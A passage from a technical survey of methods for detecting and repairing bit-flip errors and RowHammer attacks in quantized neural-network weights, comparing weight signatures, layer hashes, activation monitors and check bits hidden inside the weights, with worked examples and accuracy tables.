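Protecting only selected bits also saves less storage than lengthening the block. With 8 check bits per 64 protected bits, protecting only the top five bits of each INT8 weight lowers the overhead from 12.5% to 7.8%. Protecting every bit in 256-bit blocks lowers it to 3.9%. Doing both would lower it to 2.4%, which for the 1.73 MB classifier saves about 25 KB more than longer blocks alone. A longer block is therefore the better first step where flips are rare and interleaving breaks up clusters of errors. At a BER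 of 10^-4 or more, long blocks start to collect double errors, and protecting only the most important bits becomes more attractive.

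## Keeping small signatures on the chip and discarding damaged weights

A correcting code uses most of its check bits to locate the wrong bit. For 512 INT8 weights, or 4,096 bits, SEC-DED needs 14 check bits, while a single parity bit is enough to detect that one bit has flipped. A device that can do without those 512 weights, or fetch a clean copy, doesn't need to locate the flipped bit.

A weight signature is a short value computed from a group of weights and kept in on-chip memory. The device computes the value again when it reads the weights. If the two values differ, it reloads the whole group or sets it to zero. Zeroing the group often does little harm because most weights are small. The signatures have to be stored somewhere safe, since an attacker who could change both a weight and its signature would go unnoticed. Velčický and colleagues consider it a fairly strong assumption that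 an attacker can't change both.

### RADAR's two-bit signature

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, designed their signature around one attack, in which the attacker uses gradients, which measure how strongly each weight affects the network's error, to find the most damaging bits and then flips them in DRAM with RowHammer. They ran this attack 100 times, with ten flips each time, on each of two INT8 image classifiers, ResNet-20 (a small network with ten image classes) and ResNet-18 (a larger one with 1,000). All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 and 913 of those in ResNet-18 hit the sign bit. Most flips hit weights within 32 steps of zero, and they were scattered across each layer, so a signature that reliably detects one flipped sign bit per group would catch nearly all of them.

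The scheme has five steps:

1. Divide each layer's weights into groups of *G*, taking weights that lie apart in memory. In one illustration with 128 weights, the first group takes weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120.
2. Go through the group with a secret 16-bit key, which differs from layer to layer. Where the key bit is 1, keep the weight as it is. Where it is 0, reverse its sign.
3. Add up the results. Call the sum *M*.
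4. Keep two bits of the sum: S_A = floor(M/256) mod 2 and S_B = floor(M/128) mod 2.
5. Compare these two bits with the stored signature. If they differ, set all *G* weights to zero.

The first four steps run once before deployment to produce the stored signatures. At run time, the device repeats them whenever it fetches weights from DRAM into its cache, so it checks every weight before using it. The floor function rounds down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. In hardware, step 4 needs no division because S_A and S_B are two of the bits of *M*.

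Here is an invented group of eight weights:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight** | 5 | −3 | 12 | −20 | 7 | −9 | 31 | −14 |
| **Key bit** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Term in the sum** | 5 | 3 | 12 | −20 | −7 | 9 | 31 | 14 |

The terms add up to M = 47. Both floor(47/256) and floor(47/128) are 0, so the stored signature is 00.

Now the sign bit of −9 flips. The stored bits change from 11110111 to 01110111, which is 119. The key reverses the weight's sign, so its term in M changes from 9 to −119, and M drops by 128, to −81. Both floor(−81/256) and floor(−81/128) are −1, which is odd, so the new signature is 11. It doesn't match the stored signature, so the device sets all eight weights to zero.

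The flip changed one weight by 128. Zeroing all eight weights replaces that error with eight smaller ones, the largest being 31. If the weights all fed the same neuron, and their inputs were independent and similar in size, the typical error in that neuron's sum would fall by about two-thirds.

A flipped sign bit moves M up or down by exactly 128, so any odd number of sign-bit flips in a group changes S_B. Two flips leave S_B unchanged. They either add up to a shift of 256, which changes S_A, or cancel. Suppose the sign bit of −20 flips as well, turning it into 108. Its key bit is 1, so M rises by 128, back to 47. The signature is 00 again, and the device misses both errors. If the sign bit of −3 had flipped instead of that of −20, M would have dropped to −209, giving the signature 10, and the device would have detected the error.

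With a random key, about half of such pairs cancel. Without the key, the device would have caught both of these pairs, because each flip turned a negative weight into a large positive one. In ResNet-18, 897 of the 913 sign-bit flips were from negative to positive. The key therefore reduces detection of the standard attack somewhat, but it prevents an informed attacker from knowing which pairs cancel.

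Flips in lower bits often go undetected because they change the signature only if they move M across a multiple of 128. The chance of this is 1/2 for bit 6, 1/4 for bit 5 and only 1/128 for the lowest bit. A soft error that hits a random bit of a weight therefore has about a 25% chance of detection. The undetected errors are mostly small, but the scheme gives no guarantee like that of SEC-DED. Li and colleagues did not design for random flips, arguing that 100 of them lower accuracy by less than one percentage point.

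### Storage, and the cache it has to share

A network with *W* weights has W/G groups with two signature bits each, so the signatures take up

2W/(8G) = W/(4G) bytes.

ResNet-20 has 268,336 weights. With G = 8, the formula gives 8,386 bytes, or 8.2 KB (at 1,024 bytes per kilobyte). ResNet-18 has about 11.68 million weights, and with G = 512 it needs 5,703 bytes, or 5.6 KB. Both match the figures Li and colleagues report. The smaller network needs more signature storage because it needs much smaller groups.

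The signatures take up 3.1% as much storage as the weights for ResNet-20 and 0.05% for ResNet-18, compared with 12.5% for standard SEC-DED. But they can take up a larger share of the memory on the chip. Li and colleagues simulated a processor with eight Cortex-M4F cores, a design common in microcontrollers, with a 32 KB first-level cache and a 64 KB second-level cache. The 8.2 KB of signatures for ResNet-20 equal 13% of the second-level cache. They have to stay on the chip permanently, whereas the weights are loaded into the cache and then replaced by others.

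### Detection and recovery

On average, the signatures detected about 9.6 of the ten flips in ResNet-18. In ResNet-20 without interleaving, they detected nearly all ten with small groups but only about seven with groups of 64, because larger groups more often contain two flips. Li and colleagues also flipped ten random sign bits in a layer of 512 weights and repeated this test a million times. All ten flips went undetected in about one in 100,000 rounds with groups of 32 and one in a million with groups of 16.

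The next table gives the accuracy after zeroing, first without and then with interleaving. The storage column follows from the formula.

| Network | G | Signature storage | Accuracy after 5 flips | Accuracy after 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (90.15% before the attack) | none | 0 | 40.72% | 18.01% |
| | 8 | 8.2 KB | 82.66% / 85.64% | 80.86% / 81.07% |
| | 16 | 4.1 KB | 76.39% / 83.72% | 70.53% / 77.96% |
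| | 32 | 2.0 KB | 68.06% / 73.35% | 61.62% / 61.32% |
| ResNet-18 (69.79% before the attack) | none | 0 | 5.66% | 0.18% |
| | 128 | 22.3 KB | 66.60% / 67.51% | 62.69% / 66.33% |
| | 256 | 11.1 KB | 65.12% / 66.15% | 59.95% / 64.96% |
| | 512 | 5.6 KB | 62.89% / 62.87% | 57.46% / 60.69% |

Interleaving helps in ten of the twelve comparisons and makes almost no difference in the other two. Li and colleagues recommend G = 8 for ResNet-20 and G = 512 for ResNet-18. With these settings and interleaving, both networks are about nine percentage points below their original accuracy after ten flips. In ResNet-20, the device has zeroed at most 80 weights by then, or 0.03% of the network. That is a large loss for so few weights, and it probably comes partly from flips that escaped detection and partly from the attacker targeting sensitive places in the network.

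The table is a better guide than the abstract to the recovered accuracy of ResNet-18 after ten flips. Its best entry for ten flips is 66.33%, while the abstract gives a figure above 69%, which the version that Li and colleagues published at the DATE 2021 conference repeats. The paper's introduction and conclusion give only "above 60%".

The abstract also puts the added inference time below 1%, which is true of ResNet-18 only without interleaving.

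| Network | Unprotected | RADAR | RADAR with interleaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, G = 8 | 66.3 ms | 68.7 ms (+3.56%) | 69.8 ms (+5.27%) |
| ResNet-18, G = 512 | 3.268 s | 3.287 s (+0.58%) | 3.328 s (+1.83%) |

These times are for processing one image at a time. A device that processes several images together would read and check each weight once for the whole batch, so the overhead per image would be smaller.

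Large groups with two-bit signatures only make sense where flips are rare, such as ten in a whole network. Undervolted memory has many more flips, so zeroing every group that fails the check would remove a lot of healthy weights. At a BER of 10^-4, a group of 512 weights contains 0.4 flipped bits on average, and roughly one group in ten would fail and be discarded, often because of flips that did little harm. With groups of eight, the device would discard less than 0.2% of the network at the same BER, but at 10^-2 about one in seven of even these small groups would fail.

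### The comparison with CRC

The usual way to detect changed data is a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). It treats the data as one binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carries, and stores the remainder. Li and colleagues chose CRCs that detect any one or two flipped bits in a group of weights. The remainder takes 7 bits for a group of 8 weights and 13 bits for a group of 512.

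| Scheme | ResNet-20, G = 8: storage | Added time | ResNet-18, G = 512: storage | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR with interleaving | 8.2 KB | 3.5 ms | 5.6 KB | 60 ms |
| CRC | 28.7 KB | 17.9 ms | 36.4 KB | 317 ms |

The CRC takes 3.5 times as much storage for ResNet-20 and 6.5 times as much for ResNet-18, and about five times as much computing time for both. Applying it only to the sign bits in ResNet-18 would still take 28.0 KB and 315 ms.

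The CRC catches every single and double flip in any bit position, while RADAR misses about half of all double sign-bit flips and most flips in low bits. Comparing them at the same group size also favours the shorter signature. A 9-bit CRC over groups of 32 weights would take 9.2 KB for ResNet-20, only a little more than RADAR with groups of eight. But a device that zeroes flagged groups would then lose 32 weights per alarm instead of eight, and in RADAR's tests, groups of 32 left ResNet-20 with an accuracy of 61%. Large groups are much less of a problem for a device that can reload the weights.

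### HASHTAG: one byte for a whole layer

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) extends the group to an entire layer, which gets a one-byte signature. It checks only a few layers, chosen in advance as the most likely targets.

To rank the layers, they estimate how much the network's error would change if each weight changed sign. Trying this out for every weight would take too long, so they use a first-order approximation. Changing a weight *p* to −*p* moves it by 2*p*, which changes the error *L* by about 2p × ∂L/∂p, where ∂L/∂p is the gradient. The sensitivity of the weight is proportional to the square of this:

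S(p) ∝ (p × ∂L/∂p)².

One backward pass gives the gradients for all the weights. A layer's score is the average of its five highest sensitivities, because the attack rarely flips more than about five bits in one layer.

The signature is a Pearson hash, which works through the layer one byte at a time. It uses a table *T* that contains the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. At each step, the device combines the current hash value *h* with the next weight *x* using XOR (which gives 1 wherever two bits differ) and looks up the result in the table:

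h_new = T(h XOR x).

The last value of *h* is the signature. A secret rule determines the order in which the weights go in.

If exactly one weight in the layer has changed, the hash always changes. The changed weight leads to a different table entry, and since no number occurs twice in the table, *h* takes a different value. Every later step combines *h* with the same weight as before, so *h* stays different to the end. A second changed weight can bring *h* back to its original value, but only one of the 256 possible bytes would do this. If two or more weights have changed, the chance of a miss is therefore about 1/256, or 0.4%. Javaheripi and Koushanfar confirmed this rate on random inputs of 1,000 bytes. If the attacker changes several weights in each of two checked layers, the chance of missing both is 1/256², or about 1 in 65,000.

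Each checked layer needs 256 bytes for its table and one byte for its hash. In 50 attacks on each of six INT8 networks, very few layers were enough to notice every attack:

| Network | Layers | Average flips per attack | Layers checked | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 11 | 90 | 1 | 257 bytes |
| AlexNet | 8 | 25 | 1 | 257 bytes |
| ResNet-20 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 514 bytes |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 8 | 2 | 514 bytes |
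| ResNet-34 | 37 | 9 | 3 | 771 bytes |
| MobileNetV2 | 53 | 3 | 5 | 1,285 bytes |

A check detects an attack if at least one flip lands in a checked layer. MobileNetV2 needs the most checked layers, probably because three flips are enough to ruin it, which leaves fewer chances to catch one. To catch every flip and not just every attack, Javaheripi and Koushanfar had to check eight layers of ResNet-20 and seven of ResNet-18, which took 2.1 KB and 1.8 KB.

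The 1/256 bound doesn't apply to layers without a hash, which are 19 of the 21 in ResNet-18 and 48 of the 53 in MobileNetV2. *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) criticizes choosing in advance which layers to check. It attacked ResNet-20 three times with 20 flips, using different input images to choose the bits, and no layer received a flip in all three attacks. This doesn't contradict the HASHTAG results, since checking two layers can catch all three attacks even if neither layer is hit every time. But it does show how much HASHTAG's detection depends on the attacker choosing bits in the expected way. *SANAI* (2026) offers some support for concentrating on part of the network. It scored every weight of a ResNet-18 by potential damage and found the damage concentrated in 1% of the weights, in layers that make up a quarter of the model. Soft errors, however, can occur in any layer,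 and HASHTAG detects only those in the layers it checks.

Time, rather than storage, limits how many layers can be hashed. Hashing all 21 layers of ResNet-18 would take 277 bytes of storage, because the layers can share one table. Even with a separate table for each layer, it would take 5.3 KB, slightly less than RADAR uses. But each step needs the result of the one before, so at a few nanoseconds per step, hashing all 11.68 million weights would take tens of milliseconds.

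Javaheripi and Koushanfar report that their method, HASHTAG, is 175 to 183 times faster than RADAR when each method's time is measured as a share of inference time. The two measurements are hard to compare because RADAR checks every weight, while HASHTAG checked only some of the layers. HASHTAG's figures are also relative to inference on the CPU of a Jetson TX2 board, where ResNet-18 took 20.9 seconds per image. Inference took 0.2 seconds on the board's GPU, and the 0.7 ms spent hashing two layers would be about 0.35% of that GPU inference time, which is still low.

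A mismatch in a whole-layer hash doesn't show which weights are wrong, and zeroing an entire layer would usually make the network useless. After an alarm, HASHTAG therefore requires the user to discard the model and reload the original weights.

### When the checking code is itself in memory

Memory errors can also corrupt the program that compares the signatures. Many devices run networks that a compiler has turned into machine code. In *BITSHIELD*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) flipped the code bits of 13 such programs one at a time. On average, 2.88% of the flips reduced the network to guessing. One flip turned a harmless instruction into one that returns from the function early, which would skip any signature comparison after that point.

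BitShield, their defence, stores no signatures of the weights. It looks for signs that the network has started to reach its decisions abnormally. For each input, the program compares the output probabilities with a uniform guess, in which all classes are equally likely. It then computes the gradient of the difference with respect to the last layer's weights and adds up the absolute values to get a single number. Before deployment, the developer records the smallest, largest and average values of this number over the training data. The alarm limits are

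lower = min − 0.3 × (average − min), upper = max + 0.3 × (max − average).

To protect this check, the compiler scrambles some of its operands using a checksum of the correct program code. At run time, the program recomputes the checksum and uses it to unscramble them. If any code bit has flipped, the operands will be wrong and the number is likely to fall outside its limits. An attacker can't get around this by skipping a comparison, because the calculation itself depends on the checksum. The program also compares the checksums directly before each layer and stops early if the code has changed.

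Chen and colleagues tested this on networks with floating-point weights, simulating RowHammer attacks by opponents who knew the defence. The defence stopped 97.51% of 7,500 attempts, including all of those on the code and 92.52% of those on the weights. The 97.51% includes 63% that the checks caught, 32% in which the attacker found no usable bits to flip, and 2% in which the flips did too little damage. Nearly all attacks on unprotected programs had succeeded, so the defence made usable bits harder to find. Inference took 2.47% longer on average and 8.22% longer in the worst case, a network with 1,000 classes. With the default limits, ordinary test images caused no false alarms.

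This is a serious argument against relying on weight signatures alone on a device that keeps its program in DRAM. But BitShield can't replace signatures, because it doesn't locate or repair damaged weights. It also reacts to changes in the network's decisions, so it may miss a soft error that does only slight damage.

### Monitoring activations in hardware

Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, also look for the effects of damaged weights, but do so with dedicated circuits in the accelerator. Counters record statistics of each layer's activations, such as the share of zeros, the spread of the values and how far they differ from a stored profile of the healthy network. A small classifier decides from these numbers whether the weights have changed. If it raises an alarm, the device looks for the layers whose statistics have shifted most and computes a score for each weight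 *w* in them:

z = (w − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that layer's original weights. It resets any weight with an unusually large score to the mean, which is usually close to zero. This is a more selective form of zeroing, and for the repair the device has to store only two numbers per layer.

In tests with random bit flips in two image classifiers, the detection classifier caught 91.3% of single flips and 97.4% of sets of eight. For floating-point weights, it caught 95% to 98% of flips in exponent bits, 90% to 93% in sign bits, and 70% to 75% in mantissa bits. Most of the mantissa flips it missed would have done little damage.

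False alarms are a bigger worry, occurring in 2.9% to 4.2% of the tests with random flips. If this rate applies to every inference, a camera that processes 30 images per second would raise about one false alarm per second. A stored signature can't cause false alarms, because it matches as long as the bits are intact. In BARE-AI, a false alarm can also start a repair that erases healthy weights that happen to be large.

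How well the repair works depends on which weights the flips hit:

| Network and attack | Flips | Original accuracy | After attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 69.8% | 0.1% | 67.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 20 | 78.0% | 20.0% | 74.0% |
| ResNet-18, sign flips in large weights | 100 | 93.1% | 29.3% | 46.9% |
| ViT-B, sign flips in large weights | 100 | 81.2% | 24.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (language model) | 100 | 67.3% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
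| BERT-Large (language model) | 200 | 91.0% | 1.25% | 9.0% |

A flip that turns a small weight into a huge one is easy to find and undo. But flipping the sign bit of a large floating-point weight leaves its magnitude unchanged, so the weight is about as much of an outlier after the attack as it was before. Resetting outliers to the mean removes the wrong value without restoring the right one, and it also resets undamaged weights of the same size.

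The INT8 results are harder to interpret. Rahaman and colleagues list a "recovery accuracy" of 91% to 93% for three INT8 image classifiers. The same column gives 94.1% for the floating-point ResNet-18 in the third row of the table. That figure is higher than the network's original accuracy and twice its accuracy after repair, so the column can't be the share of images that the repaired network classifies correctly.

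The hardware adds less than 4% to the chip area, less than 3% to the energy and about 10% to the inference time (6.3% with only 20 counters). These figures are for a tiny neural network that would run on the chip. The detection rates come from a larger set of classifiers running in software, and Rahaman and colleagues don't report how much accuracy is lost in going from those classifiers to the tiny network.

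They also stress that the overhead of monitoring, unlike that of an error-correcting code, doesn't grow with the number of flips it handles. The same is true of RADAR and HASHTAG. The monitor's real advantage over RADAR is that it needs only a few kilobytes of on-chip memory, even for a large network. But it can raise an alarm only after damaged weights have affected an inference, while RADAR checks the weights first.

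### Zeroing or reloading

Li and colleagues chose zeroing because they expected it to be slow to stop the system, wait to download a clean copy, or switch to a backup system. In *Crossfire*, Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) agree that reloading causes delays, but they object that zeroing lowers accuracy because it removes healthy weights along with the damaged one. It also can't return the network to its original state, so someone has to test the network again to find out how well it still works.

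Reloading time depends on where the clean copy is stored. Devices that load their weights from flash at start-up can reload them from there. A flash chip with four data lines running at 100 MHz delivers about 50 MB per second, so reloading all of ResNet-18 would take about 0.23 seconds. That is 7% of one inference on the processor that Li and colleagues simulated, but longer than one inference on the Jetson's graphics processor. Reloading a single group of 512 weights would take about 10 microseconds if the flash chip stores the weights of each interleaved group together.

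A device with a clean copy in flash can also do both by zeroing the damaged group at once, finishing the current inference at reduced accuracy, and then reloading the group. For ResNet-18 with groups of 512, accuracy after ten flips would be around 61% until the reload and then return to nearly 69.8%, with any remaining loss due to flips that escaped detection.

Liu and colleagues built a small backup of this kind. They modify a few neurons to draw attacks to the weights connected to them, and keep copies of only those weights in protected memory. For a ResNet-34 with 22 MB of weights, the copies take up 99 KB, and restoring the damaged weights takes 0.69 ms, compared with 14 ms for an inference. The other weights have no backup, so the method is of little use against soft errors.

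Zeroing also does less harm if the device can locate the damage more precisely. Kummer and colleagues store a two-byte hash for each row and each column of a weight matrix, and look for damaged weights where a failing row and a failing column cross. For a matrix of 256 by 256 INT8 weights, these hashes and a four-byte hash of the whole matrix take 1,028 bytes, almost exactly as much as RADAR with groups of 16. If a damaged weight lies outside the matrix's original range, the device tries to undo the flip by clearing the weight's highest bits. Otherwise it zeroes the weight, unless it has a backup copy. It then uses the hash of the whole matrix to check whether the original weights have been restored. To make recovery more likely, Kummer and colleagues set the smallest 75% of the weights to zero before deployment, so that zeroing a damaged weight often restores its correct value.

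They tested their method and RADAR on INT8 graph networks, which predict the properties of molecules. After up to 25 bit flips from the standard attack, their method restored prediction quality to its original level, while the best of the older methods reached 98.6% of that level. Their method also restored every weight exactly in more than half of these cases, which RADAR's design doesn't allow. The gap in prediction quality is small, so zeroing whole groups did little lasting harm, at least in these networks. Locating the damage gets harder as flips accumulate, because three damaged weights in different rows and columns produce nine crossings.

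*RobustNCL* (2026) describes a simpler repair that needs no signatures. It replaces any weight outside the range seen in training with a typical value for its layer, and stores these few typical values in radiation-hardened memory. This suits floating-point weights better than INT8 weights, which already fill the available range on at least one side of zero, so a damaged weight has little room to fall outside the range seen in training.

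Zeroing handles permanent faults better than reloading does, because a reloaded weight goes back into the same stuck DRAM cell and fails the next check. Zeroing still works because the device zeroes the weights on the chip, after reading them from DRAM.

A microcontroller with no second copy of its weights has to zero damaged groups, so it needs small groups. For the 1.73 MB image classifier from the MCUNet family, signatures for groups of eight would take 54 KB of SRAM. If the device could reload damaged groups, it could use groups of 512, and the signatures would take less than 1 KB.

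## Hiding check bits inside the weights

For the 1.73 MB image classifier from the MCUNet family, standard SEC-DED adds 216 KB of check bits. Some designers avoid this extra storage by putting the check bits inside the weights, where some bits carry little or no information. Flipping the lowest bit of a weight changes its value by only one step, and in a small weight one of the high bits repeats the sign. Using these bits takes no extra memory, but it has other drawbacks, such as retraining, coarser weights or a decoder on every read.

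### Giving up the lowest bit

Qin, Sun and Vucinic (2017), in *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors*, stored each weight as a 16-bit number marking its position between the smallest and the largest weight. They then used one of the 16 bits as a parity bit, which left 15 for the value and added no storage. If a weight fails the parity check, the device sets it to zero, which they call weight nulling. Going from 32-bit floating point to 16 bits had lowered their digit recognizer's accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, so losing one more bit should have little effect on accuracy.

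They measured the highest BER at which each network kept at least 95% of its original accuracy.

| Task | Tolerated BER, no protection | Tolerated BER, weight nulling |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| Small photographs, ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 2 × 10^-5 | 10^-3 |
| Cats and dogs | 10^-6 | 2.5 × 10^-4 |
| Film reviews, errors in the recurrent layer | 0.012 | 0.015 |
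| Film reviews, errors in the word-embedding layer | 0.012 | 0.023 |

The tolerated BER rises most for the two photograph classifiers, by factors of 50 and 250, and little for the networks that already tolerated about 1%. At a BER of 0.021, about a quarter of the digit recognizer's weights fail the parity check and are set to zero. Another 4% contain an even number of flips, which the check misses. The network still keeps 95% of its accuracy, which reflects the ease of the task as much as the protection.

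Qin and colleagues also tried a way of storing weights that needs no check bit. In ordinary binary, flipping the top bit moves a weight by half the range. They grouped the bit patterns by how many 1s they contain and put the groups in order, so a single flip always leads to a pattern in a neighbouring group. For 16-bit weights, they bound the worst error at 37% of the range, down from 50%, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved only slightly.

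Giving up the lowest bit is a much bigger sacrifice in an INT8 weight, because it leaves 128 possible values instead of 256.

### The spare bit in a small weight

Guan and colleagues found a bit that can be removed without losing precision. In two's complement, bit 6 equals the sign bit for every number from −64 to 63. For example, 5 is 00000101 and −20 is 11101100. The weight 97 is outside that range and needs both bits, because it is 01100001. They measured nine image classifiers and found that more than 99% of INT8 weights lie within 64 steps of zero, so almost every weight has a spare bit.

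Eight INT8 weights fill a 64-bit block. If seven of them are small enough to free one bit each, 57 bits remain for data and seven can hold check bits. Six check bits are just enough to locate a single error, since 2^6 = 57 + 6 + 1. The seventh stores the overall parity, which SEC-DED uses to detect double errors. The result is a (64, 57) code, meaning that 57 of its 64 bits hold data.

The decoder also needs to know which weight in each block is allowed to be large. In trained networks, large weights occur in all eight positions about equally often, and recording their locations would take extra storage. Guan and colleagues instead train the network so that a large weight can appear only in the eighth position. They start from an already trained network and repeat two steps for each batch of training images:

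1. Run an ordinary training step, using the INT8 weights to compute the outputs and updating a floating-point copy.
2. Look at the first seven weights of every block. Set any value above 63 to 63 and any value below −64 to −64, and change the floating-point copy to match.

This lowers accuracy sharply at first. SqueezeNet, a small mobile network, normally has 57.01% accuracy in INT8. In the first round, its accuracy was 31.38% before the second step and 11.54% after it. It recovered to 57.11% after 46,000 rounds, or about four passes through the training data. VGG16, a much larger classifier, needed 20 passes to come within 0.01 percentage points of its INT8 accuracy. The other networks recovered in a few thousand rounds. Guan and colleagues also tried a more elaborate optimization method, but it did not reduce the number of large weights in the wrong positions.

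### Encoding one block

This example uses the weights 5, −3, 12, −20, 7, −9, 31 and 97. The code extends the earlier 12-position example to 63 positions, with check bits at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The data bits fill the remaining positions in order, first seven bits from each of the first seven weights (all but bit 6), then all eight bits of the last weight.

| Weight | Usual bits | Positions that hold a 1 | Check bit | Stored bits | Value if read without decoding |
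|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 00000101 | 9, 11 | check 1: 0 | 00000101 | 5 |
| −3 | 11111101 | 12, 13, 14, 15, 17, 19 | check 2: 0 | 10111101 | −67 |
| 12 | 00001100 | 23, 24 | check 4: 1 | 01001100 | 76 |
| −20 | 11101100 | 27, 28, 30, 31 | check 8: 1 | 11101100 | −20 |
| 7 | 00000111 | 39, 40, 41 | check 16: 1 | 01000111 | 71 |
| −9 | 11110111 | 42, 43, 44, 46, 47, 48 | check 32: 1 | 11110111 | −9 |
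| 31 | 00011111 | 51, 52, 53, 54, 55 | overall parity: 1 | 01011111 | 95 |
| 97 | 01100001 | 57, 58, 63 | none | 01100001 | 97 |

Combining the binary forms of all the positions in the third column with XOR gives 111100, so checks 32, 16, 8 and 4 are 1, and checks 2 and 1 are 0. The data bits contain 31 ones and the check bits contain four. The total, 35, is odd, so the overall parity bit is 1. Each check bit replaces bit 6, next to the sign bit, as in the design published by Guan and colleagues.

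Now suppose the sign bit of 7, in position 35, flips. Checks 32, 2 and 1 fail, which gives a syndrome of 35, and the number of 1s becomes odd. The decoder therefore inverts the bit in position 35. It then copies the sign bit of each of the first seven weights into bit 6, which restores the original eight numbers.

The last column of the table shows that four of the eight weights are badly wrong in their stored form, even though no bit has flipped, so the decoder has to work on every read. Guan and colleagues say that in hardware that already has SEC-DED logic, copying the sign bits takes only some extra wiring and no extra time. A processor without such logic would have to decode the weights in software.

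### How well in-place check bits work

Guan and colleagues flipped random weight bits in three networks, ten times at each BER. They compared their method with standard SEC-DED and with an INT8 version of weight nulling, which adds a ninth bit to each weight to trigger zeroing. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percent, for two of the networks.

| Protection | Extra storage | ResNet-18, BER 10^-4 | ResNet-18, BER 10^-3 | SqueezeNet, BER 10^-4 | SqueezeNet, BER 10^-3 |
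|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.35 | 72.96 | 9.39 | 64.83 |
| Parity with zeroing | 12.5% | 0.59 | 4.35 | 0.66 | 8.16 |
| SEC-DED | 12.5% | −0.03 | 2.80 | 0.12 | 5.37 |
| In-place SEC-DED | 0 | −0.08 | 2.96 | 0.12 | 5.19 |

The in-place code performs as well as standard SEC-DED, with differences well within the scatter between runs. It should have a slight advantage, because its 64-bit codewords are about a fifth less likely to contain a double error than SEC-DED's 72-bit ones. Parity with zeroing takes as much storage as SEC-DED but performs worse. At a BER of 10^-3, it zeroes nearly 1% of the weights, most of which SEC-DED would have repaired.

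The accuracy drops for unprotected weights at 10^-3 can't be percentage points subtracted from the accuracies that Guan and colleagues list, 69.07% for ResNet-18 and 57.01% for SqueezeNet. They may be relative drops, or they may be drops in top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's top five. The comparison between the methods holds either way.

This is the strongest evidence that INT8 networks can be protected without extra memory when memory errors are rare and scattered. However, the manufacturer has to retrain every new version of the network before release, which requires training data, and the device has to decode the weights on every read. Like standard SEC-DED, the method no longer achieves full recovery at a BER of 10^-3.

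### Other places to find room

Opportunistic parity, introduced by Burel, Evans and Anghel (2021) in *Zero-Overhead Protection for CNN Weights*, also keeps its parity inside the weights. *Repair Brain Damage* (Lu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest technique of this sort, which changes the lowest bit of a weight if needed to get the right parity. On average, half the weights already have the right parity and stay unchanged.

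*Value-aware Parity Insertion ECC for Fault-tolerant Deep Neural Network* (Lee and Yang, 2022) chooses where to put the check bits based on the weight's magnitude. The method needs no retraining and reduces parity storage. Lee and Yang report that it avoids any accuracy loss at bit error rates 15.1 times as high, on average, as in-place SEC-DED can handle, and 122.5 times as high as weight nulling can.

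Floating-point weights have spare bits too. Ruiz García's *On improving the robustness of CNNs using In-Parameter Zero-Space ECCs* describes 2024 work that stores check bits in the insignificant and invariant bits of BF16 weights, again without retraining. The top exponent bit is an obvious candidate because it is almost always 0.

E3-CODE (Kamineni and colleagues, 2026) also embeds an error-correcting code in the weights. According to *SANAI*, it applies the same policy to every layer and bit position. *SANAI* also criticizes earlier embedded codes for relying on integer programs, which are optimization problems that can take very long to solve.

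Lu and colleagues adjust the weights slightly so that certain weighted sums of them are exactly zero, which avoids reserving any bits for checks. In their example, the last row of a weight matrix equals minus the sum of all the other rows, so without errors the layer's outputs (before biases) add up to zero. If the outputs don't add up to zero, the device looks for the smallest set of changes to the weights that would make all the weighted sums zero again. On a small digit recognizer, this worked with up to 210 wrong weights in a layer of about 200,000.

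Repairing the weights means solving a linear program, which would be slow on a microcontroller. The test also used floating-point weights, and rounding them to INT8 would change the sums unless the designer allowed for it.

### How SANAI moves the check bits to other layers

When a scheme hides check bits in the weights they protect, a cluster of errors can damage the data and the check bits together. *SANAI* (November 2026) moves the check bits to different layers. It protects the parts of the network where bit flips do the most damage and stores their check bits where the network best tolerates small changes. It requires no retraining.

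Preparing a network takes four steps:

1. Flip 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measure how much accuracy drops. Rank the layers by this drop.
2. Select the most sensitive layers until they contain about 20% of the weights, or 40% for the larger networks. The remaining layers become carriers.
3. In the selected layers, take the top three bits of 16 weights, or the top four bits of 12 weights. Compute 88 parity bits for these 48 bits with a BCH code that can correct 12 errors.
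4. Write the parity bits into the low-order bits of the carriers, scrambled with a secret key.

At run time, the device extracts the parity bits, corrects the top bits of the protected weights and leaves their lower bits unchanged.

With one parity bit per carrier weight, the device carries out step 4 by XORing the parity bit with a bit derived from the key and writing the result into the lowest bit of the weight. It needs the right key to recover the parity bit, because a wrong key produces a random bit. The key is mainly a protection against attackers.

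The BCH code comes from a family with 127-bit codewords, each with 50 data bits and 77 parity bits. So 11 of the 88 stored bits are probably padding to fill whole bytes.

### The ceiling of 48%, and what it does to the carriers

The parity has to fit into the carriers. If a share ρ of the weights is protected in *K* bit positions, the parity comes to ρ × K × 88/48 bits per weight of the whole network. The carriers make up a share of 1 − ρ, and in the *SANAI* tests each can hold up to five hidden bits. The parity therefore fits if

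ρ ≤ (5 × 48) / (5 × 48 + K × 88).

For K = 3 the ceiling is 47.6%, reported as "about 48%" for the method. For K = 4, which is used for most of the ImageNet networks, it is 40.5%. Beyond the ceiling, the rest of the parity goes into the low bits of the protected layers.

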